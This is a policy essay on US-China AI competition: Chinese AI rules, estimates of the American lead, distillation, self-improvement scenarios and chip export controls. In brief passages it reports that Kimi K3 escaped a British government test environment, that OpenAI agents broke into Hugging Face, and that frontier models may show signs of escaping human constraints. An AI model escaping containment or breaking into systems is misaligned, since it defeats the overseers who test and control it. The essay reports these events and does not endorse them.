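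In early 2024 China's cybersecurity standards body, TC260, explained how companies should test themselves for the assessment. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers they sample must be acceptable. TC260's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found political requirements have since become more common in China's technical standards for generative AI.

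In April 2026, China's CAC and four other agencies issued measures for chatbots that offer sustained emotional companionship, according to the University of Cologne. The measures ban virtual partners for minors. By August the government had issued almost 200 "key standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), though the number does not measure how strict they are.

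China still has no general AI law, as Caixin (财新网) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November an official of the state planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law and to set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The agency had made a similar promise about the law in July, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). China's highest court has taken a fairly mild approach to liability. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault.

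### Political content and severe risks

Three months spent training a chatbot not to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings delay a company as much as three months spent testing whether it would help someone make nerve agents. Chinese content rules therefore slow Chinese developers, which reduces q, the term in the break-even condition for the added chance that an American safety measure makes the United States lose its lead. The rules do almost nothing to reduce the danger from Chinese models, so they should reassure an American who fears being overtaken but not one who fears that a careless Chinese developer will cause a disaster.

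Even the reassurance about speed is limited, because the 2023 measures cover services for the public inside China. A developer can train a model, use it for research and sell it abroad without passing the assessment. Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue outside the country, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of accounts from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

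Most Chinese texts on severe AI risks are guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes two versions of a safety framework published under the CAC's direction. The first, from September 2024, said that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

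The closest thing to a practical duty is a set of joint guidelines that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines say developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Chinese standards also allow developers to hire outside safety assessors. However, the rules in the table do not require anyone to test whether a model can help with weapons, which is one of the main subjects of the American state laws.

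Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse gets comparatively little attention. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported on a state-led test of models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

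### Leniency as a strategy

Zhang thinks most foreign observers misread the Chinese rules, which in her view offer the public little protection and serve mainly to help the industry grow. She borrows the idea of the "expressive power" of law, that a law can change people's behaviour by shaping their expectations and coordinating them, even if it is rarely enforced. The 2023 measures showed investors and companies that the government supported generative AI, and helped ministries, local governments and companies pool data and computing power. Beijing is the industry's investor, supplier and customer as well as its regulator, so she doubts it will commit to strict rules. She concludes that leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

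The change between the draft and the final measures supports her view. Regulators did something similar in 2026 with the rules on AI companions. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final rules left out requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale but strengthened protections for children.

Her comparison with the United States is weaker now than when she published it in early 2024, because Trump has since revoked Biden's order and the state laws don't require anyone to wait for permission. Chinese companies may well have an advantage over European ones, but a Chinese company that needs a security assessment for its home market is hardly freer than an American competitor that needs none.

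Beijing can also change policy quickly. Between 2020 and 2022 it punished its technology companies faster than American and European regulators could, and frightened investors away from consumer technology. Zhang doesn't recommend the lenient approach to anyone, and warns that regulation may fall behind the technology until there is an accident or even a disaster.

### Enforcement and what developers do

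Chinese authorities have firmly enforced the rules on information. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group not to build ChatGPT into their platforms. Shortly before the generative AI measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders. Otherwise, enforcement comes in bursts. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, quotes a 2025 report that calls it "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven". A Chinese developer's burden may therefore be lighter than the written rules suggest one year and heavier the next.

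We know less about whether developers test for severe risks. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results published at or before launch. Companies may have run tests without publishing them. The count also includes models from 2021 that were too weak to be dangerous, and it covers no American companies, so it is a poor measure of the difference between the two countries. Still, nine in 857 is very few, and outsiders cannot credit developers with unpublished tests.

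Voluntary promises have not filled the gap. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. DeepSeek did not join the second round of a similar Chinese scheme. However, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published a strategy for reducing risk and the results of its own tests for frontier dangers. Moonshot also removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a step the 2023 measures do not require. Its earlier model, Kimi K3, escaped from a British government test environment in August 2026, much as American models have done.

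Graylin found that frontier developers in China generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the government and consider the existing rules burdensome. Several people told him that if the United States cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because a developer short of chips will test less thoroughly. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they may be right, since testing and training compete for the same chips. Still, a company with more chips would not have to spend them on tests.

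Chinese developers as a group therefore face substantial content controls and much lighter requirements on severe risks. The claim that China does not regulate AI is false, but an American testing law would still impose duties that Chinese developers mostly don't have.

### The same objection in Beijing

Chinese commentators make a similar argument with the countries reversed. After Amodei called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described the proposal as an attempt to protect American dominance. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that tougher testing and outside audits would "slow competitors more than the leaders themselves". Another analyst, Zhang Xiaorong, said that the leading companies wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers".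 The article also quotes Sacks, who had called the proposal regulatory capture. Amodei's essay gave his Chinese critics some support, because it also backed continued chip controls and argued that democracies must stay ahead.

Others in China accuse the Americans of carelessness. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a July commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, 钟言 (2026) discussed how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The writer blamed an American approach that leaves development to the market and pays little attention to safety, and also said that Europe's strict rules were bad for innovation. Sacks says much the same about Europe and China.

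On 16 November the journal itself published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). 青原 wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

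The essay makes it harder to argue that nobody in power in Beijing worries about these dangers. Xi Jinping had already said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". But neither the essay nor Xi's remark binds Chinese developers. The essay doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. It also criticizes certain countries for continuing to impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, asks for room for industry to experiment, and proposes starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief.

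When each government cites the other as a reason not to regulate, both countries can end up with fewer rules and no advantage. Abiri's title, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, refers to this outcome. Zhang describes one way it can start, with American chip controls sharpening the rivalry and giving Beijing even less reason to regulate strictly. An American official can then cite Beijing's leniency as a reason to avoid safety rules at home.

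In a slightly modified version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Each scores 3 if both adopt serious safety rules and 1 if neither does. If only one adopts them, it scores 0 and the other scores only 2, because its own unsafe systems can hurt it too. Adopting the rules is then the better choice for a government that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If both governments put the chance at 60 percent, both adopt. If a year of speeches about the other side's recklessness lowers it to 40 percent, neither does, although both would still prefer that both adopt.

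The numbers are invented, and a government that believes it can win outright would give the lone racer a higher score. An agreement that both sides could verify would spare each from guessing what the other will do. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, and China's short account of the meeting added little detail. Carrying out such an agreement would also require officials who can test frontier models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for this testing and that China has a similar problem.

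## How large the lead is and what would close it

A testing law that binds only American developers matters most if China is close behind them. In June 2026 Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Moriarty. Other estimates from 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months or more, depending on what people measure and how they convert scores into time.

### The lead in months

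The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached an estimate close to Sacks's. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as able as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so CAISI put the DeepSeek model eight months behind.

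Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks in a similar way. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, estimates the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Epoch's index and on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The newest figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, meant for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a public model with secret weights had matched or beaten its score.

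| Source and date | Chinese models | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | The best at each date | Epoch's index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
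| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3 (93 days) |

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count. So China leads the United States by about three months in open-weight models, but trails it in the models that matter most to the objection.

### Why the estimates disagree

In the same month, Kimi K3's lag was more than three times as long on Epoch's index as on the Intelligence Index. Chinese developers do especially well on short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, which make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index. Scaling01 prefers Epoch's index because it accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, and considers the Intelligence Index a guide to everyday usefulness.

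Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, not eight. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and found V4 Pro close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and also found a larger gap on private tests, with open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private results are probably closer to the truth, because developers can train for a public test and its questions can end up in their training data by accident.

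Raschka's way of counting days gives the shortest lag his data allow. It puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind in July 2024 because OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier, but Llama had not caught up with GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, which sets the best score of each period to 100, gave GPT-4o 95.5 and Llama 86. DeepSeek's V3 was the first open-weight model to roughly match GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

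The size of the lead also depends on the date it is measured. With no new release, a lag grows by one day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Moonshot had been selling access to the Chinese model since 23 October, when it was only 52 days behind.

Scores fluctuate even more. In October 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary on the release, wrote that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro would cut the gap on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gave the scores as 55 for K3.1 Pro and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, after new American releases, the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). An official who checked in late October would have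 seen near parity. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index also found near parity, with a gap of 2.7 percent between the two countries' top models.

A lead in points is hard to convert into months because the rate of progress changes. Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points since January 2026, and that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, an 8-point lead equals nearly seven months, but Epoch's count from release dates is four months. Both figures can be right if the frontier rose at about 24 points a year in 2026.

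All of these estimates compare publicly available models. Anthropic's staff had its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners got it. Scaling01 thinks that American companies hold back their strongest models, and that their more thorough safety testing could add another month to the true lead. If so, the measured lead already reflects the delay from that testing, and a law requiring the same testing would not shorten it further.

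For frontier models in general, a lead of three to eight months is a fair summary, and the true figure is more likely in the upper half of that range because private tests are harder to prepare for. On almost any estimate, the lead is small enough that a law making developers wait three months before each release would be a concern. But a 5 percent slowdown, near the top of the plausible range for testing and disclosure laws, would take five years to use up a three-month lead and almost 12 years to use up a seven-month one.

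### The lead in compute

The American lead in chips is much larger. Alexander put it at about ten to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter chip controls, cites one study's projection that if the United States strengthens its restrictions, it will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. It also cites a projection, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

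The Huawei figures only approximate the ratio that matters, between the compute available to American and Chinese developers, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use American chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not legally import, and notes that federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Counting only Huawei's output therefore understates the compute Chinese developers have, and changes in chip rules could move the ratio in either direction.

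Higher spending by US companies suggests that the gap will last for some time. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. He said that American data centres were reaching a gigawatt of power and using hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

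Alexander's rule of thumb is that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, which would put Chinese models at least 12 months behind. The gap is smaller than that on every recent estimate, so Chinese developers are getting more out of their chips, or more help from elsewhere, than the rule implies.

### How a lead shrinks

Some of this help comes from published research. In 2017 Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Chinese developers publish too. Chan describes how Zhipu adopted a DeepSeek method for cutting the computation a model needs. Ideas also travel towards the leader. Arbel and Tokson mention reports that Meta set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

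Researchers also take what they know to new employers, which Arbel and Tokson count among the main ways AI knowledge spreads. How much this contributes is hard to estimate, since nobody outside the companies can see what a new employee passes on.

Stealing a model's weights could erase a lead much faster. Arbel and Tokson note at least one known breach of a major AI company and think security at American developers often could not stop a capable state. But the Chinese models released so far don't look stolen, because a developer with the weights of the best American model would have had no reason to release one months behind it.

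Sometimes competitors only need to know that a method works, as when DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 after 130 days, by Raschka's count. Many researchers had already suspected that models would do better if they spent longer on a problem, but before o1, a company testing the idea risked wasting a great deal of money.

Leads in some technologies last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the knowledge is in factories and the habits of experienced engineers. Building AI models depends more on code and ideas, which are easier to transfer.

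The most disputed channel is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the total would be 16 billion tokens, well under 1 percent of the more than ten trillion that a developer might use to train a large model. So the companies could not have copied the whole model this way. But a small amount of good material can teach a model to reason through problems or use software tools, skills that developers work on in the last stages of training.

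Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tougher action against them, so its account needs support from others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns, according to Chan. Arbel and Tokson add that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly called itself ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. This is weaker evidence, because V3 could have learned to do this from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the web.

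### Whether the follower slows when the leader does

Because of these channels, a slowdown in the United States might also slow China. mtslive's *America First*, an essay about proposals to slow AI development, points to a tension between two claims American companies make. They warn that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it, but they also say that Chinese developers advance by copying American models. A developer that only copies can catch up, but it then has nothing left to copy. If Chinese progress depends on public American models, mtslive argues, the United States might be able to slow AI everywhere by acting alone, without a treaty.

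Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and a safety measure slows it to 80 percent of its normal speed for a year. It would make 9.6 months' worth of progress in that year.

- An independent follower keeps its full speed and makes 12 months' worth of progress, so the lead falls by 2.4 months to 4.6.
- If half of the follower's progress depends on the leader, the follower slows to 90 percent and makes 10.8 months' worth. The lead falls to 5.8 months.
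- If all of its progress depends on the leader, it also makes 9.6 months' worth, and the lead stays at seven months.

If the leader runs at 80 percent speed for a year, its lead at the end of that year is 7 − 2.4(1 − d) months, where d is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader. Even if none of the follower's progress depended on the leader, the leader could run at 80 percent speed for almost three years before losing its lead.

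The example is too simple in assuming that the follower slows at once. A follower that only repeats what the leader did seven months ago still has seven months of the leader's earlier work to repeat, so it continues at full speed for those seven months. By then the leader is only 5.6 months ahead, measured in months of progress at its old pace. The lead stays there for as long as the slowdown lasts, although a comparison of release dates would still show seven months.

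The effect of a slowdown on the lead also depends on whether the leader slows releases or research. If American companies delay releases while their research continues at full speed, a follower that depends on public models has less to learn from, and the private lead grows. If they slow the research itself, the lead shrinks unless the follower depends entirely on those models.

Nobody has measured d. Mtslive cites the researcher Gavin Leech's rough breakdown of where Kimi K3's abilities come from, but doesn't know how confident Leech is in it, and calls the whole argument speculation. Scaling01 is sure that distillation accounts for some of the Chinese gains but not sure how much. The leading Chinese developers have made faster measured progress than American ones since the autumn of 2025, possibly because of distillation. But following a proven path would also speed up progress, and the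 two Chinese companies in the comparison were the fastest-growing.

Hacking ability is a better clue, because American companies block many requests for help with it. A model trained on answers copied from theirs would therefore learn more about writing software than about attacking it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found roughly this pattern. Kimi K3 was near the frontier in coding, but in 41 tests on flaws in the Chrome browser it never took control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder took the results as support for the claim by Kratsios, the White House adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's technology.

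Three months later, Moonshot's next model made this explanation less convincing. The version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained without removing hacking material solved far more of the company's own hacking tasks than K3 had. If Moonshot's test is fair, the company either worked out on its own how to teach a model hacking or got past the American filters.

American developers had also tightened their defences against distillation over the summer. 佘 describes two months in which Chinese companies released no flagship models, and many people concluded that these companies could not manage without copying. 佘 treated the release of K3.1 Pro as a clear counterexample. Moonshot says that K3's improvement came mainly from its own changes to the model's design. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's lag when it published its weights fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. The shorter lag is hard to explain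 if nearly all of Moonshot's progress came from distillation, though the company may have collected answers before the defences improved. It also doesn't show that Moonshot is independent, because the company can still learn from American releases which abilities are achievable.

Chan similarly thinks that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. The evidence rules out a share of zero and makes a share of one unlikely, so a seven-month lead could be anywhere from 4.6 to 7 months after the hypothetical year. The share could also change. In Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan argues against treating China as a permanent fast follower, a developer that mainly reproduces what the leader has shown to work. He points out that China leads in electric cars and solar panels, and that its government can redirect money quickly when it sees an opportunity.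 If American companies stopped advancing for several years, Chinese developers would have a strong reason to do more original research, and the share would probably fall.

### If AI speeds up its own development

The strongest reason to protect even a small lead is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The developer with the best model would then use it to build a still better one. Anthropic argues that compute strengthens this loop, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and use its models to find more. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation and closed the gaps in its chip controls.

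Suppose that an AI's ability to do research doubles in six months, and that each further doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. On paper, the doublings would become infinitely fast after 30 months. A rival follows the same path three months behind. At the start, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as its rival. After 27 months it is almost nine times as capable, and after 29 months 74 times. The gap in capability grows even though the lead stays at three months, because progress is much faster near the end. If a safety measure had delayed the leader by a month early on, it would be about 30 times as capable as its rival at the same point on its path, instead of 74 times.

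On these assumptions, a delay of a few weeks could matter a lot, although it would hardly matter when progress is steady. The follower might also learn less from releases than it does now. R1 came only four months after o1 partly because OpenAI had released o1 publicly. A developer that used its best model only for its own research would leave competitors nothing to distill and might not reveal that its method worked.

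Krishnan accepts that every month would count in such a world if the race were close, but he gives little weight to self-improvement that happens without people and time to adjust. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the growth would be fast enough. Returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and a model's performance improves more and more slowly as a developer adds compute. Better ideas also can't produce chips or power stations immediately. A shortage of chips would favour the United States, while a shortage of electricity would favour China, which added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan.

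A reader who replied to Krishnan's essay raised a different doubt. A leader that is a million times ahead in ability may still be only a few months ahead in time, and a rival that starts improving itself later but at a faster rate will overtake it. In the example above, the follower would win if each of its doublings took 25 percent less time than the last, instead of 20 percent less. It would then reach the end of its path after 24 months, or 27 counting the three-month delay. The reader was mainly unsure whether the leader could use its brief advantage to stop others from following, for instance by buying up all the chips.

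The leaders show little sign so far of pulling away, although AI already writes most of their code. In July 2026 scaling01 found that OpenAI was gaining 14.3 points a year on Epoch's index, while Moonshot, with far fewer chips, was gaining 13.8. Anthropic was gaining 25, but only 18 without Mythos Preview. If self-improvement had begun to matter, Chinese models would be falling further behind, even when the gap is measured in months, because a developer that improved faster each year would pull away from a rival with less compute. Raschka's figures show no such trend, though they would not include any progress that American companies have kept private.

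## Export controls and the claim that they strengthen the rival

The American lead in compute is partly the result of policy. Since October 2022 the US government has limited the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of these chips, argues that the limits are helping China. His opponents think the limits are the best protection for the American lead.

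### What the United States allows

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and grants or refuses licences. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as tightening over the long term "in fits and starts". The limits depend on a chip's performance, so Nvidia designed weaker chips that met them, including the H20. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

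The Trump administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule would have sorted every country into licensing tiers and controlled the weights of some AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026.

In late 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The chips pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff. Few reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

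China was also restricting imports of the chips. It issued import licences case by case, and the first deliveries under them went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia's licensed sales to China then rose to $2.4 billion in its third quarter. Nvidia stopped the shipments in November, although the US still permitted them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

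By then the government was closing a different route. The controls had covered selling chips but not renting them, so a Chinese company could legally train a model on banned chips in a Malaysian data centre. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need one too, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up somewhere else.

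The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. He was back in the job by 3 December, when he testified to the Senate and acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips into China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had obeyed the law (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

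| Nvidia chips | American policy on sales to China, December 2026 | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper generation (H200) | Licences case by case, with a 25 percent tariff | Nvidia stopped selling them in November |
| Blackwell and newer | Banned | Some arrive through smugglers, and Chinese companies have rented others abroad |

Congress may write some export controls into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that party leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, another would require companies to track exported chips, and the third would restrict chip-making equipment. None had passed by 4 December.

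### Huang's case against the controls

Huang made his case at length in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued the other side. His premise was that China already has plenty of compute. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on a fairly ordinary amount of fairly ordinary hardware, which China also has. Chinese factories can make chips with 7-nanometre technology, which is several generations old, and Huang considers these chips roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper, which developers used to train most of today's models. He argued that Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, because China has spare electricity and empty, fully powered data centres.

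If China has enough chips anyway, refusing to sell it more does little to slow its AI, but Huang thinks the refusal helps Huawei a lot by giving it the customers Nvidia has lost. Chinese programmers then learn to write software for Huawei's chips, and since China publishes many of the world's open-weight models, those models may come to run best on Chinese hardware. Countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia that adopt the models would then have a reason to buy the chips too. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei's chips first.

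He also thinks scarcity makes Chinese researchers better. He said that because they are short of compute, they "come up with extremely smart algorithms", and he credits algorithms with most of the progress in AI. This seems inconsistent with China having plenty of compute, though he may mean that they have enough to be dangerous but less than they would like.

Huang told investors in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and was "effectively closed to US industry", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Chip makers fund the design of new chips from sales of current ones, so on this view the controls also transfer research money from Nvidia to Huawei.

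Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He wants China to buy somewhat older chips and stay dependent on American technology.

Patel pressed Huang on an apparent contradiction between his claims that Nvidia's chips were good enough to beat Huawei's in China and that China would do the same things without them. Huang replied that people who can't get the better product take the only one available. That explains why Huawei's sales rise, but if Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips because they can do more with them, then selling them the chips lets them do more. When Patel made this point, Huang said the chips were better because they were easier to program. He then accepted that Nvidia would be sending China compute, but said "So what?" and argued that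 America would also benefit.

### Would China build its own chips anyway?

Amodei disagrees. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he wrote in July 2026. His company argues that Beijing was determined to make its own chips long before the controls began in October 2022. The industrial plan Made in China 2025 and a national investment fund for chip makers were both years old by then. Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten that Western companies have sold China technology for decades in the hope of keeping a market there, and that China has repeatedly copied it and made better versions. He expects Beijing to use American chips while building its own, because it can order its companies to keep developing chips even when imported ones are cheaper.

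Events in 2026 mostly support this. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing refused most deliveries. EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the H200s it had licences for, and that it took a $0.4 billion charge. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing refused because it would rather build demand for its own chip industry, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If he is right, the Chinese government is protecting Huawei's market and would continue to do so without the American controls.

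Huang could answer that Beijing became this protective because of the controls. Nvidia had a very large share of the Chinese market before them, and a government that had seen Washington suddenly cut off the H20 had good reason to want a domestic supplier. This is plausible, though nobody can test it, but it is mainly an argument about what the United States should have done in 2022. Huang told Patel that it was "not too late", but Beijing then turned down most of the H200s it could have had.

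His comparison with 5G is weaker. In remarks prepared for a House interview on 1 December, he said that America should not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G" and give up leadership in AI infrastructure. He had told Patel that government policy was to blame for the loss of the American telecommunications industry. But America's big makers of network equipment left the business before the government cut Huawei off from American suppliers in 2019. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business in 2011.

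### What Chinese developers do without enough chips

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* quotes Chinese executives who say a lack of compute is holding them back. One, at a large cloud company, described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge" and dismissed the concern that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said something similar about shortages. Anthropic notes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who may be trying to influence American policy. Executives also have a motive to say they need the chips, because their companies want to buy them.

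Chinese companies' behaviour is better evidence. Chinese developers have bought smuggled chips despite the expense and risk, and have trained flagship models in rented data centres abroad despite the inconvenience. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, though some of that work may have happened legally outside China. Anthropic cites American government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model as of May 2026 on chips that the United States bans from sale to China.

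None of this would make sense if Huawei could supply enough good chips at home. DeepSeek still seems to have depended on American hardware for its most demanding work, which suggests that the outcome Huang most fears has not happened in training. Huawei could win the easier business of running finished models well before that happens. This would give Huang's warning some support, because the software that companies write to run models is part of what he wants to keep on American chips.

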